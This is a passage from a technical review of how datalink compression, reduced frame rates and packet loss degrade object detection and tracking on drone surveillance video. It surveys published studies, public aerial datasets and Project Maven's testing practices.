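The opposite mismatch can arise when an operator collects training images over the downlink but runs the detector on the aircraft, where the video is still clean. Katakol and colleagues tested this case for road scenes. Networks trained on compressed images did better on clean test images than on test images compressed to match the training set. The extra detail helped more than matching the training images did, so there is no reason to degrade the aircraft's own video to suit the model. Accuracy improved further when the researchers used a neural network to put plausible texture back into the compressed training images.

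### Training for video codecs

JPEG is a convenient way to degrade training images, but it may not be a good substitute for a video codec, because it doesn't produce the smears and ghosts that H.264 does. *A Controlled, Internally Audited Negative Result* (2026) compared the two for software that detects faked videos. It scored detectors by area under the curve, the chance that the software ranks a random fake above a random genuine video. Detectors trained on H.264 video scored 7.5 points higher on heavily compressed H.264 than those trained on JPEG images with the same PSNR. Including heavily compressed examples in the training set added only about 1.9 points. Deepfake detectors look for faint traces that compression easily disturbs, so the choice of codec may matter less for finding vehicles.

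What a network learns from some video codecs carries over well to others. Siyavashi and colleagues trained one version of their network on only H.265 and AV1, then tested it on H.264 at CRF 43. It scored about 0.78, compared with 0.626 for the original network, and almost matched the version trained on all three codecs. A team that doesn't know which encoder its next drone will have can therefore still benefit from training on other encoders.

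Training on compressed images may not help software that relies on movement. Poyser and colleagues tested a network that recognises human actions in H.264 clips. One half of the network processes single frames and the other processes optical flow, an estimate of how each part of the picture moves between frames.

| CRF | Single frames, clean-trained | Single frames, retrained | Motion, clean-trained | Motion, retrained | Combined, clean-trained | Combined, retrained |
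|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 78.9% | (same) | 70.1% | (same) | 83.5% | (same) |
| 30 | 78.5% | 78.6% | 37.4% | 34.3% | 72.2% | 70.6% |
| 40 | 74.6% | 75.9% | 39.0% | 9.3% | 70.9% | 67.1% |
| 50 | 44.2% | 62.5% | 15.3% | 6.7% | 41.5% | 56.2% |

Retraining helped the single-frame half, especially at CRF 50, but made the motion half much worse. Overall accuracy fell except at CRF 50. The researchers suggest retraining only the single-frame half. The motion results need some caution, because the clean-trained version's accuracy had already fallen from 70.1% to 44.9% between CRF 23 and CRF 25. Raising CRF by two increases the quantisation step by only about a quarter, so something besides compression may have changed, such as how the team calculated the flow.

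*A Preprocessing Framework for Video Machine Vision under Compression* (2025) also found a small benefit for action recognition. Fine-tuning two networks on compressed video reduced the bitrate needed for the same accuracy by about 5%, compared with 12 to 18% for altering the video before encoding.

None of these video experiments used aerial footage. An operator could fill that gap with memory-card recordings, which the Linköping group used for its tests. The operator would label the objects once, then run the clips through the drone's own encoder at the bitrates of its link. The labels would remain valid at every bitrate, but some would cover objects that are no longer visible after compression. Those labels need care, because training a detector to report a vehicle where only bare ground remains would teach it to raise false alarms. Such objects have to be preserved before transmission,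 for instance by an encoder that uses more of its bits for the smallest objects, as Qi and colleagues propose.

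## Tracking objects when video is compressed or frames are missing

Most of the experiments so far scored each picture separately. To know where a vehicle is going, an operator needs software that finds it in successive frames and recognises it as the same vehicle, a task called multiple object tracking. Usually, a program called a tracker links the detector's boxes from frame to frame and gives each object an identity number.

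Single-frame scores don't capture all the damage because they don't reflect when misses occur. Suppose a car is in view for 50 frames and the detector finds it in 40. Recall is 0.8 whether the ten misses are scattered or consecutive. A tracker can often bridge scattered misses, but after a long gap it may treat the car as a new one. Many trackers also don't confirm an object until the detector has found it in about three successive frames, which filters out false alarms. If the chance of detection per frame falls from 0.9 to 0.6, and misses are independent, the chance of three detections in a row falls from 73% to 22%.

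Compression can cause such gaps even when nothing moves. *Why is the video analytics accuracy fluctuating* (2022) describes a test of YOLOv5 on a static scene, using compressed video and frames taken directly from the camera. The number of objects the detector found varied from frame to frame in both cases. Removing compression cut the largest variation from 17.4% to 13.0% on one measure and from 19.0% to 17.4% on another. Most of the variation therefore had other causes, perhaps including sensor noise.

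### Scoring a tracker

Multiple object tracking accuracy (MOTA) combines three kinds of error:

MOTA = 1 - (misses + false alarms + identity switches) / real objects

Each quantity is a total over all frames, and an identity switch occurs when the tracker changes an object's number. For example, four vehicles in view for ten frames make 40 appearances. If the tracker misses six, reports two that don't exist and switches one identity, MOTA is 1 - 9/40 = 0.775. Papers usually multiply the score by 100. The score can fall below zero because errors can outnumber appearances. *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (2026) reports near-zero and negative scores on video of flying drones in the thickest fog.

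MOTA counts a switch only once, however long the wrong number lasts. If the tracker makes no other error but swaps two of the four vehicles' numbers after the fifth frame, MOTA is 1 - 2/40 = 0.95. An operator following either vehicle would be watching the wrong one half the time. A second score, IDF1, pairs each real object with the one track that fits it best over the whole video:

IDF1 = 2 x IDTP / (2 x IDTP + IDFP + IDFN)

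IDTP is the number of boxes that belong to the right track, IDFP the number that don't, and IDFN the number of sightings missing from the right track. Here the values are 30, 10 and 10, so IDF1 is 60/80 = 0.75. *RAMOTS* (2025), which describes a drone tracking system, points out that MOTA mainly measures detection and IDF1 mainly measures linking.

### How far a vehicle moves between frames

The simplest way to link two boxes is to check how much they overlap. The table is for a car 4.5 metres long driving at 15 metres per second, seen from above at a ground resolution of 10 cm per pixel, so the car is 45 pixels long.

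| Frames per second | Movement between frames | In pixels | Overlap of old and new box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.5 m | 5 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 3 m | 30 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 7.5 m | 75 | 0 |

If the tracker requires an overlap of at least 0.3, it needs about 6.2 frames a second to follow the car. It needs about 5.2 to follow a person half a metre across walking at 1.4 metres per second, so a slow object can need almost as high a frame rate if it is also small. Halving the resolution halves both the object's size and its movement in pixels, so the overlap stays the same.

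Many trackers predict where an object will be from its past speed. This works well for a car, since even hard braking at 5 metres per second squared shifts it only about 0.6 metres from its predicted position in half a second. But the tracker needs two linked boxes to estimate a speed, so it must make the first link without a prediction. At 2 frames a second, the rate of Gorgon Stare, those first two boxes don't overlap. Human viewers in an older Army study, however, detected vehicles equally well at 1 and 30 frames a second.

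The drone's own movement is often the larger problem. Suppose a camera with a 60-degree view and 1,920 pixels across turns at 10 degrees per second. At 5 frames a second, the whole picture shifts by about 64 pixels between frames, more than twice as far as the car. In the drone videos of *MMOT* (2025), objects moved 14.4 pixels between frames on average, and the drone's motion accounted for 14.1 of those pixels. Boxes overlapped by only 0.30 on average from one frame to the next, compared with about 0.9 in two older drone collections, VisDrone and UAVDT. A tracker that does well on the older collections may therefore fail on faster flights even if the link delivers every frame.

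### The Simon Fraser University study

Tanaka, Harell and Bajić (2022), in *Does Video Compression Impact Tracking Accuracy?*, found almost no published evidence for the common belief that compression harms tracking. They blamed this partly on a lack of uncompressed video with labelled tracks. A test on footage that is already compressed can't isolate the effect of the second encoding, because the first round of rounding errors changes the result of the second. For example, rounding a coefficient of 26 to the nearest multiple of 16 gives 32, an error of 6. If the camera has already rounded it to the nearest multiple of 20, it becomes 20 and then 16, an error of 10.

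The researchers took 12 uncompressed clips that engineers use to test codecs and whose tracks their group had labelled. They encoded each clip with H.265 at every combination of eight values of the quantisation parameter, from 18 to 46, and four values of the motion search range, from 8 to 64, which gave 384 measurements. The motion search range limits how far the encoder looks for a matching block in another frame. YOLOv3 detected the objects, and the tracker SORT linked the boxes between frames using their overlap and predicted movement.

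Since some clips were much harder than others, the researchers subtracted each score from the MOTA of the same clip without compression. They then fitted a regression that explained this loss by the quantisation parameter, the search range and the product of the two. A t-test checked whether each effect could plausibly be zero. For the quantisation parameter, the probability of so strong a result by chance was below one in a billion. For the search range it was 0.83, and for the product 0.77, so only quantisation had a demonstrable effect. The fitted relationship is

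average MOTA = 58.81 + 2.97 / (QP/52 - 1)

where QP is the quantisation parameter. The regression implies a score of about 54.5 for uncompressed video.

| Quantisation parameter | Average MOTA from the formula | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 54.3 | 0.2 |
| 30 | 51.8 | 2.7 |
| 38 | 47.8 | 6.7 |
| 42 | 43.4 | 11.1 |
| 46 | 33.1 | 21.4 |

A separate test at each setting found a significant loss even at 18, which is high-quality video. Tanaka and colleagues conclude that light compression may also affect tracking, but a loss of 0.2 points would make no practical difference, and the evidence for it is weak (p = 0.03). The p-values in the regression are probably too small as well, because the 384 measurements come from only 12 clips and the four search ranges gave nearly the same score each time. These doubts don't matter at a setting of 46, where the loss is large.

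The search range could still matter on a datalink. Tanaka and colleagues fixed the quantisation parameter, so an encoder that found a poor match could use more bits for the residual and keep roughly the same picture quality. On a link with a fixed bitrate, it would have to quantise more coarsely. The clips weren't aerial. The study also gives no separate detection scores, so its results don't establish whether tracking suffers more than detection does.

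### Tracking with fewer frames

In *Real-Time Multiple Object Tracking*, Murray (2017) tested tracking on aerial video at falling frame rates. Drones filmed up to ten people at a time from heights of 10 to 45 metres. Murray ran a neural detector and a version of SORT on all the frames, then on every second frame, and so on down to one frame a second. The scores cover only the frames the tracker received. The first version in the table predicted movement and linked boxes that overlapped. The second assumed that people stood still and linked nearby boxes of similar shape, whether or not they overlapped.

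| Frames per second | MOTA, linking by overlap | People mostly lost, linking by overlap | MOTA, linking by distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 47.2 | 37 of 226 | 39.8 |
| 15 | 42.6 | 66 of 226 | 41.0 |
| 10 | 37.3 | 101 of 226 | 40.0 |
| 6 | 29.1 | 130 of 226 | 35.6 |
| 3 | 12.8 | 178 of 226 | 24.8 |
| 2 | 6.4 | 202 of 222 | 17.6 |
| 1 | 2.8 | 204 of 221 | 9.5 |

"Mostly lost" means the tracker followed a person for at most a fifth of the time. Linking by distance was worse at 30 frames a second, causing twice as many identity switches, but better at 10 or fewer.

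MOTA also fell when Murray gave the tracker hand-marked boxes, so the detector was not the cause of the decline. With overlap linking, MOTA on these boxes was 98.2 at 30 frames a second, 91.4 at 15 and below 84 at 10. Most of the errors were people missing from the output, not people with the wrong ID number. With the neural detector, recall fell from 57.7% at 30 frames a second to 18.6% at 3, while precision stayed at about 86%.

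Part of the loss comes from the tracker's settings, which Murray kept the same at every frame rate. Three detections in a row take a tenth of a second at 30 frames a second but three seconds at one frame a second. A tracker tuned for slow video would probably have lost fewer people. Slow onboard hardware that skips frames can cause the same problem as a limited datalink.

Pedestrians filmed from the ground are easier to track at low frame rates. In a test in *Tracking without bells and whistles* (2019), both MOTA and IDF1 held up fairly well down to 5 frames a second. The pedestrians moved slowly relative to their size in the picture, and the paper warns that its method depends on small movements between frames.

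Newer trackers compare objects by appearance. *Self-Supervised Real-Time Tracking of Military Vehicles in Low-FPS UAV Footage* (Kostiv, Adamovskyi and colleagues, 2025) describes a tracker for combat video that runs at about 5 frames a second and is degraded by streaming and compression. The team collected 119 drone videos from Telegram, X and YouTube and marked the vehicles with 58,897 boxes. Their network represents each vehicle together with its surroundings, because vehicles of the same type look almost identical from the air.

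The system scored a MOTA of 51.4 and an IDF1 of 56.9, with 471 identity switches. If the score covers all the marked boxes, identity switches lowered MOTA by less than one point, and missed vehicles and false alarms caused nearly all of the shortfall from 100. Kostiv and colleagues then shrank the images used in the linking step from 1,280 pixels wide to 160. MOTA barely changed, at 51.3, but IDF1 fell to 54.1 and switches rose to 579. Linking therefore needs little detail once the detector has found the vehicles. They did not compare these results with full-rate or cleaner video, so it is unclear how much the stream lowered the scores.

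Frequent detection failures were also the main reason MOTA was lower than on ground-level video in *Breaking Smooth-Motion Assumptions* (2026), a drone benchmark with violent camera movement, and shifts in viewpoint made it harder to keep each object's identity consistent.

Matching people by appearance can work across much longer gaps when the aim is only to count them. *Video Individual Counting and Tracking from Moving Drones* (2026) tested methods on frames 0.04 to 6 seconds apart. Competing methods did best at about one second and got noticeably worse as the gap grew, while the paper's own method stayed stable over the whole range. A drone on a very narrow link could therefore still support a count of distinct people by sending a good picture every few seconds, even if nobody could follow their movements in between.

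### Lost packets and repaired frames

Packet loss removes some frames at irregular intervals and damages others. Nobody appears to have published tracking accuracy on aerial video at known packet loss rates. The nearest measured case is *Lost in Transmission* (Chang and Fu, 2022), which sent general video in H.264 over a simulated network connection. The connection used UDP, which does not resend lost packets, so the decoder had to hide the gaps with its standard error concealment. Lost key frames left moving smears and blocks, and other losses could freeze the picture.

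The test used PrDIMP, a tracker that receives the position of one object in the first frame and then follows it. The score, AUC, is the share of frames in which the overlap between the tracker's box and the true box exceeds a threshold, averaged over all thresholds.

| Packets lost | AUC | Change from the lossless stream |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6 | |
| 0.01% | 61.7 | none |
| 0.1% | 61.0 | -1% |
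| 1% | 51.8 | -16% |
| 10% | 25.6 | -58% |
| 20% | 16.4 | -73% |

The original files scored 70.5, so streaming cost almost nine points before the researchers dropped any packets on purpose.

The sharp drop between 0.1% and 1% packet loss fits the way predicted frames depend on each other. A 1 Mbps stream with 1,400 bytes of video per packet sends about 180 packets in a two-second group of pictures. If packets are lost at random, 84% of the groups arrive complete at 0.1% loss and 16% at 1% loss.

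The scores probably understate the damage to a live feed. Chang and Fu matched each received frame to the original frame it most resembled and scored the tracker against that frame's labels. When the picture freezes, the tracker is therefore scored as correct if it marks where the object was at the moment of the freeze, even though a commander relying on that output would have an old position.

Missing frames could raise the tracking score. With no packet loss, AUC was 69.1 at a bandwidth limit of 0.12 Mbps, compared with 60.9 at 100 Mbps. The lower limit cut the median clip from 12.4 seconds to 1.5, and a tracker that starts from the right position has less time to lose its object in a short clip. A trial that scores only the frames that arrive can therefore make tracking over a poor link look better than it is.

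Training on damaged video helped much less than compression-aware training had helped detectors. Chang and Fu tested this on software that recognises human actions, replacing half the training clips with versions damaged by packet loss. At 20% loss, accuracy rose from 33.9% to 36.9%, but on clean video it fell from 64.8% to 59.9%. A frame made blocky by compression still shows roughly the right scene, but a smear from packet loss can cover the object completely, so there is less for training to recover.

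Sending a smaller picture helped more. On a simulated Wi-Fi link with 0.57 Mbps and 4.77% packet loss, reducing the height from 240 to 144 lines raised action recognition accuracy from 43.3% to 55.2%. The smaller picture lowered accuracy by 3.3 points on clean video and might lower it far more for small objects in drone footage. Switching to H.265 lowered accuracy on the same link to 38.8%. The researchers used default settings, but the result is a reason not to choose H.265 based on loss-free tests such as the one in Linköping.

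*SkyHaul* (2020) describes a high-speed radio network that carried 4K video at 60 frames a second from drones to an object detector in the cloud. The detector was 97% as accurate on this video as on the drone's lossless recording. Over a competing network, lost frame data reduced that figure to as little as 10% on a 440 Mbps stream. The stream had far more data than any detector needs, so a lower bitrate would probably have worked much better on the competing network.

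A drone can also choose which frames to drop. *Adaptive Data Transport Mechanism for UAV Surveillance Missions in Lossy Environments* (2024) presents software that learns to select the most useful frames, while the receiver fills the gaps by interpolating between the frames it receives. With room for half the frames, its F1 score was about 45% higher than that of random selection. That comparison doesn't measure how much accuracy was lost by dropping the other half. Interpolating between two frames requires waiting for the later one, which adds delay to a live feed.

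Chen and colleagues propose a stronger repair. Their encoder turns video into a list of entries from a learned codebook, and a neural network on the ground reconstructs missing entries from several received frames. They judge the result by video quality and viewer experience. For recognition, the risk is that the network could erase a vehicle by filling a gap with plausible ground, or show a vehicle that has already left. Video quality scores might not reflect either error, so a test would have to run a detector and tracker on the repaired video and compare the output with the drone's own recording.

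## How clean the public aerial training images are

Comparing received video with the drone's own recording assumes that the recording is clean. Researchers assume the same of their training and test images, which for drones often come from a few public datasets. Few of those images are uncompressed. The compression damages them much less than a narrow link would, but the datasets' creators rarely recorded how much.

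### Where the pictures come from

Four datasets illustrate the problem. VisDrone covers city traffic, and DOTA covers ships, vehicles, harbours and other objects in satellite images. Okutama-Action consists of staged scenes with up to nine people at a baseball field in Japan (Barekatain, Martí and colleagues, *Okutama-Action*, 2017). SeaDronesSee shows swimmers and boats, and its paper, *SeaDronesSee* (Varga, Kiefer and colleagues, 2021), explains how they were filmed. *Comprehensive Analysis of the Object Detection Pipeline on UAVs* (Varga, Koch and Zell, 2022) lists the file formats of the other three.

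| Dataset | Recording | Released pictures | Compression before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisDrone (detection images) | Small drones | JPEG at quality 95, about 960 to 2,000 pixels wide | JPEG, and probably the drone's codec before that |
| DOTA-2, a later version of DOTA | Satellites | PNG, a lossless format | JPEG artifacts in some images |
| Okutama-Action | DJI Phantom 4, 3840 x 2160 at 30 frames a second | Frames at the recorded size | Codec and bitrate not stated |
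| SeaDronesSee | Several drones, 3840 x 2160 video and stills up to 5456 x 3632 | PNG | Codec and bitrate not stated |

None of these accounts mentions video received over a downlink. The 4K frames almost certainly came from memory cards, since even DJI's much newer Matrice 4T sends its live view at only 1920 x 1080. Some other collections contain footage that has passed through a network. *Benchmarking the Robustness of UAV Tracking Against Common Corruptions* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2024) reports that the tracking dataset DTB70 includes YouTube recordings, and Kostiv's combat videos came from Telegram, X and YouTube. Without the original recordings, nobody can measure how much quality the uploads lost.

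A lossless format such as PNG can hide earlier compression because it stores exactly the pixels it receives, including any errors a video encoder has made. One of the SeaDronesSee drones was a Mavic 2 Pro, which records at up to 100 Mbps. At 3840 x 2160 and 30 frames a second, that is 0.40 bits per pixel, about a thirtieth of the 12 bits per pixel in the uncompressed video. A frame extracted from that recording and saved as PNG takes up far more space than it did in the video but contains no more detail.

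Varga, Koch and Zell saw JPEG artifacts in some of DOTA-2's PNG files and concluded that at least one step in making the dataset had been lossy. *On the Robustness of Object Detection Models on Aerial Images* (He, Ding and colleagues, 2023) nevertheless describes datasets such as DOTA as containing only clean, high-quality images.

The same dataset can also be available at two levels of compression. The SeaDronesSee project's website supplies tracking frames as PNG, while the software library DataEval provides a JPEG version of the second-edition detection images. Two teams that report results on SeaDronesSee may therefore have trained on different images.

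### How much the clean baseline has already lost

Codec engineers need pristine video, but Jia, Ye and colleagues (2023) warned in *Learning to Compress Unmanned Aerial Vehicle (UAV) Captured Video* that drone video usually carries slight compression from the aircraft's own encoder. They took 14 clips from VisDrone and two other drone collections, then shrank and cropped them to get something close to pristine.

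Shrinking a frame averages out compression errors, because each remaining pixel combines several recorded ones, about 14 when a 3840-pixel-wide frame shrinks to 1024 pixels. At that size, a 100 Mbps recording has 5.7 bits per pixel, compared with 0.057 for a 1 Mbps stream. The difference in quality is less than 100-fold, since many of the recording's bits described detail that shrinking removes. JPEG compression at quality 95 adds little damage. In the thermal experiments, it lowered Cascade R-CNN's mAP by only 0.001.

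The premise that models learn from clean images is therefore roughly right, if "clean" means lightly compressed and often shrunk. For most objects, a baseline score on these images should be close to the score on uncompressed ones.

Small, faint objects may be an exception, because people draw the boxes on the recorded frames. If compression during recording has erased a distant swimmer, nobody can label that swimmer, and detectors aren't penalized for missing them. This inflates both the clean score and the share of objects that appears to survive further compression. Estimating the size of this error requires uncompressed aerial footage, and the uncompressed clips that Tanaka and colleagues used for tracking were not aerial.

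The same limit applies to experiments that use these datasets as the best case for comparison. Xu compared H.265 video with the released frames of VisDrone and Okutama-Action, which the paper calls "source frames". A vision-language model answered 64.7% of questions about the scenes correctly from the source frames and 59.6% from 100 kbps video. The 5.1-point difference measures only the accuracy lost in the second encoding.

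### What light JPEG compression costs

In 2022, Varga, Koch and Zell tested how camera and image settings affect detection from the air. They ran Faster R-CNN, CenterNet, EfficientDet and YOLOv4 on VisDrone, DOTA-2 and SeaDronesSee, with no added compression and with JPEG at quality 90 and 70. On average, mAP fell by about 2.7% at quality 90 and 5.3% at quality 70. If these are relative losses, like the percentages elsewhere in the study, a detector with an mAP of 0.400 would drop to 0.389 and 0.379.

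The file savings varied much more than the accuracy losses:

| Dataset | Starting format | Saved at quality 90 | Saved at quality 70 | File size at 70 relative to 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisDrone | JPEG, quality 95 | about 25% | almost 50% | about 0.7 |
| SeaDronesSee and DOTA-2 | PNG | about 86% | about 93% | about 0.5 |

The starting format probably explains most of the difference, though Varga and colleagues attribute it to image content. VisDrone's files had already been compressed with JPEG, so compressing them again could save much less. The last column compares one JPEG setting with another, which largely removes this effect, and the datasets are much closer there. The remaining gap may well reflect content, since a busy street is harder to compress than open water.

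For VisDrone, "no compression" therefore meant JPEG at quality 95, so compression may have reduced the models' accuracy slightly more than the study reports.

Varga and colleagues do not state explicitly whether they trained their models on compressed images. They report training each configuration with three random seeds, and compression quality was one of the settings that defined a configuration, so they probably trained new models at each quality and tested them on images of the same quality. If so, the 2.7% and 5.3% losses remained even after training on compressed images, and an off-the-shelf detector would probably lose more.

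These losses look large next to the thermal results, in which Cascade R-CNN lost only about 1% of its mAP at JPEG quality 75, with or without retraining. The loss here was 5.3% at quality 70. Smaller objects are a likely reason, although the detectors and images also differed. With three seeds per setting, some of the loss at quality 90 could be chance, and a few models did not follow the general trend.

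Resolution mattered more than light compression. In a final test, the team combined JPEG at quality 90 with a colour depth of 4 bits per channel instead of 8, and used greyscale for VisDrone. These changes lowered EfficientDet's mAP by 1 to 7%. Raising the longest side of the images from 1024 to 1280 pixels then brought its mAP to 23 to 29% above the original baseline, at the same number of frames per second. Part of that gain may come from the cropped-window training the team used to fit the larger images into memory.

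Shrinking clean images, a usual step in preparing them, can reduce accuracy more than JPEG compression does. The study shrank SeaDronesSee's pictures from between 3,840 and 5,456 pixels wide to 1,024, which reduces a swimmer from 20 pixels across to about 4 or 5. The Okutama-Action person detector, trained on 512 x 512 inputs from 4K frames, performed poorly when people were too small, which happened above about 30 metres.

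Compression at quality 70 is also mild compared with what a narrow datalink requires. The supplement shows example images at quality 50, 20 and 10, where the damage becomes visible, but the team did not test detectors at those settings.

### Benchmarks that damage images on purpose

He and colleagues tested much stronger compression. Their benchmark, DOTA-C, applies 19 kinds of damage, each at five levels, to the 937 test images of DOTA's first version. The damage types come from ImageNet-C, a well-known test for image classifiers, and include noise, blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression. They trained the detectors only on undamaged images, so the scores measure how well models trained on clean images handle damaged ones.

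The description of DOTA-C does not give JPEG quality values, but the dataset presumably uses those in the published ImageNet-C code, which are 25, 18, 15, 10 and 7. Even at 25, the mildest level, the smallest quantization step in the standard JPEG table is 20, which is enough to erase the faint 2 x 2 target from the earlier worked example. At quality 95, the smallest step is 1, and much of the target survives.

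The table shows AP at an overlap of 0.5, averaged over the five levels. "Pixelated" images have fewer, larger pixels, similar to video that a drone has shrunk to fit the link.

| Detector | Clean | JPEG | Loss from JPEG | Pixelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 73.4 | 50.4 | 31% | 53.1 |
| RetinaNet | 68.4 | 46.4 | 32% | 48.0 |
| ReDet | 76.7 | 52.4 | 32% | 59.4 |
| RoI Transformer with ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 51.5 | 32% | 53.6 |
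| RoI Transformer with ConvNeXt-T | 75.0 | 58.5 | 22% | 56.7 |
| RoI Transformer with Swin-L | 77.7 | 58.6 | 25% | 55.3 |

The last three rows show the same detector with different backbones, the part of the network that extracts image features. ConvNeXt-T is about the same size as ResNet-50 and scored slightly lower on clean images, but JPEG compression lowered its score by about a third less. A newer backbone can therefore recover some accuracy without training on compressed images. A larger network of the same type did not help, as ResNet-152 scored 48.2 on JPEG images, lower than ResNet-50.

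All 11 detectors in the main comparison lost between 30 and 35% of their AP to JPEG, although their designs differ a lot. This suggests that the loss depends more on the images, or on the backbone that nearly all of them shared, than on how a detector draws its boxes. These losses are averages over five levels of compression, so they don't show where the decline starts. The chart of results by level doesn't show it either, because it averages all 19 kinds of damage. An operator therefore can't use DOTA-C to choose a JPEG setting, and would most want results between its mildest level and the quality of 70 in the 2022 study.

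Other aerial benchmarks concentrate on noise and weather. *A Comprehensive Study on the Robustness of Image Classification and Object Detection* (2023) presents DOTA-NN, which adds seven "natural noises" to DOTA images at five levels each. Liu and colleagues built UAV-C, a benchmark for trackers that follow one object through drone video. They made its 9,843 damaged videos by applying 18 kinds of damage to 193 clips, but did not include compression or packet loss.

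UAV-C is still useful because it tests several kinds of damage together. Averaged over 12 trackers, rain lowered the success score by 3.3%, defocus by 13.8% and Gaussian noise by 20.3%. If these effects were independent, all three together would have lowered the score by about 34%, but the measured drop was 51.3%. Low resolution, coarse quantisation and lost packets might also reinforce each other on a datalink, and testing each separately would then underestimate their combined effect.

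### How JPEG damage differs from video damage

DOTA-C's JPEG results are a weak guide to H.264 or H.265 video, even at a similar level of quantisation. JPEG compresses each picture separately, in fixed 8 x 8 blocks, so a parked car and a moving one of the same size and contrast suffer roughly equal damage.

A video encoder can send a rough version of a parked car in one frame and add detail in later frames, so the car may become sharper. A moving car needs constant new corrections and may never get enough of them. Errors also travel with the copied blocks until the next key frame, when the picture can change abruptly, and a detector may find a car in one frame and miss it in the next.

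Moderate H.264 or H.265 compression also tends to produce blur where JPEG produces a visible grid, because the video codecs smooth the edges between blocks. At 50 kbps, the example frames from Rudol and colleagues show macroblocking, in which large blocks lose their texture.

Testers can't use DOTA to study video compression because its still images lack the motion that a video encoder relies on. VisDrone's video clips and Okutama-Action do have motion, so testers can run them through a real encoder, as Xu did, though the results will also include the effects of the drone's original encoding.

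### What a dataset would have to record

Re-encoding a recording reproduces the codec's effects on the video but not the datalink's. To capture both, a dataset would need the onboard recording and the video that reached the ground, from the same flight and camera.

The second version would take up almost no extra space. An hour of recording at 100 Mbps takes 45 GB, and an hour of received video at 1 Mbps would add 0.45 GB. Collecting it would not be unusually difficult either, since the Okutama-Action team filmed all but one of its scenarios with two drones at once. The SeaDronesSee team stored 12 values for each frame, including altitude, speed and camera angle, but none describes the encoder or the link.

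The following records would let a tester reproduce the link:

| Record | Why a tester needs it |
|---|---|
| Codec and bitrate of the onboard recording | Shows how clean the baseline is |
| Codec, encoder preset, resolution and frame rate of the downlink | The same bitrate can produce very different pictures |
| Key frame interval or intra refresh setting | Determines how long damage lasts |
| Quantisation setting of each frame | Shows when the encoder had to coarsen the picture |
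| Achieved bitrate as well as the target | Encoders can miss very low targets |
| Time and sequence number of every packet sent and received | Shows when losses and delays occurred |
| Decoder and its method of hiding gaps | Repeated pixels can mislead a detector |
| Capture time of each frame, in both versions | Allows labels to carry over from one to the other |

The capture times matter most for scoring, because they let people label only the onboard recording and have software transfer the boxes to the received frames. Objects in frames that never arrived would count as missed. The tester would also know how old a frozen picture is, which Chang and Fu's scoring could not take into account.

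An average loss rate can't replace the packet log because it doesn't show whether losses come in bursts. Xu's link emulator drops packets independently of one another, while radio interference or a hill can block many in a row. In the earlier example of a 1 Mbps stream, random loss of 1% left only about 16% of the groups of pictures complete. Losing the same number of packets in bursts of 18 would leave roughly 90% complete. An operator would see constant short glitches with random loss, and mostly good video with occasional long failures when losses come in bursts.

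A tester could also use the log to apply the same pattern of losses to other footage. An hour of video at 1 Mbps takes about 320,000 packets of 1,400 bytes, so a log with 20 bytes per packet would be smaller than 7 MB. Dataset owners who can't publish their video for privacy or security reasons could still publish the log.

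## What military programmes and test guidance say about transmitted quality

Armed forces are well placed to make the paired recordings that public datasets lack, because they control the aircraft, the link and the ground station. Public documents don't show whether they make such recordings or test recognition software at transmitted quality. Project Maven, the Pentagon's best-known recognition programme, tested its models in flight before fielding them, so some of its tests probably used video that had crossed a real link. The Pentagon's manual on testing AI requires test data that represent operations, but it doesn't mention video, bitrates, codecs or lost frames. Militaries rarely publish test plans for software in use, so tests at different bitrates may exist even though none are public.

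### The video behind Project Maven

Deputy Secretary of Defense Bob Work launched Maven in 2017 because drones were producing full-motion video faster than analysts could process it, according to SCSP's *Sensing the Threat 2026* (2026), a think-tank report. Maven's core function was object detection. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reports that AI experts had advised the Pentagon to start with a narrow problem with plenty of data, where an occasional failure would not be disastrous. The project chose video from the small ScanEagle drone and two larger aircraft, the MQ-1C Gray Eagle and the MQ-9 Reaper.

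Maven's first software went to the Middle East in December 2017, after six months of development. Intelligence analysts at US Special Operations Command used it on ScanEagle video. ExecutiveGov reported at the time that the software ran on computers that received the video feed, and that the team planned to move it onto the drones later. Maven's first detector in the field therefore worked on transmitted video. By May 2018 the project had delivered half a dozen capabilities, and commands in Africa and the Middle East were using its video software, according to Defense Daily.

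These accounts name the aircraft but don't specify whether the team trained on video recorded on board or on the stream received on the ground. An archive kept by ground stations would normally hold the received stream, since that is what analysts work with. If Maven used such an archive, its training images already contained the link's damage, whether or not anyone planned it. They would still match some feeds better than others, because a small drone has a smaller antenna than a Reaper and may have to compress its video more heavily.

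### An accuracy of about 80%

A week after combat trials began, Project Maven's software identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, which cites the news site Defense One. The word "accuracy" does not specify what the 80% measures. Suppose the camera sees 100 vehicles, compression erases 20 of them, and the detector reports 80 boxes, 64 of them correct. Precision is 64/80, or 80%. Recall is also 80% if analysts count only the vehicles visible in the received video, but 64% if they count all 100 that the camera saw.

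UAS Vision reports that Jack Shanahan, the general in charge of the project, called the first deployment "prototype warfare" and that the team refined the algorithm six times in about eight days. The report doesn't explain what changed between versions. Adding images from the live feed to the training data would have given the software compression-aware training in the field. Adjusting only the confidence threshold might have shown analysts more weak detections, along with more false alarms, but it would not have taught the software anything new about degraded pictures.

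No published analysis appears to trace Maven's errors to image quality or rule it out as a cause. Unfamiliar terrain, unusual vehicles and poor video can all lower accuracy in the first week, and a single percentage can't separate their effects. One reason to suspect the video is that the Air Force added Maven capabilities to its DCGS ground stations, where Pentagon testers had earlier reported frozen and degraded full-motion video. It is not known whether those faults lasted until Maven arrived.

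### How Maven tested its models

The fullest public account of Maven's tests is in the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a report on testing AI for the Air Force. The Maven team first checked data quality and tested each model, then tested the models with other equipment in an integration laboratory and finally in live flights. The models had no formal performance requirements. Users accepted a model if they and the Maven team agreed that it performed adequately under operational conditions, compared with what they could do without AI.

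The model tests used withheld data that the model's supplier had never seen. *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a chapter of the same National Academies report, says that one contractor's software cut the time for such an evaluation from months to hours ("DAF" is the Department of the Air Force). The chapter adds that such tools validate a model's accuracy only "in isolation". A model can therefore pass without being tested on video in which the decoder has concealed missing data.

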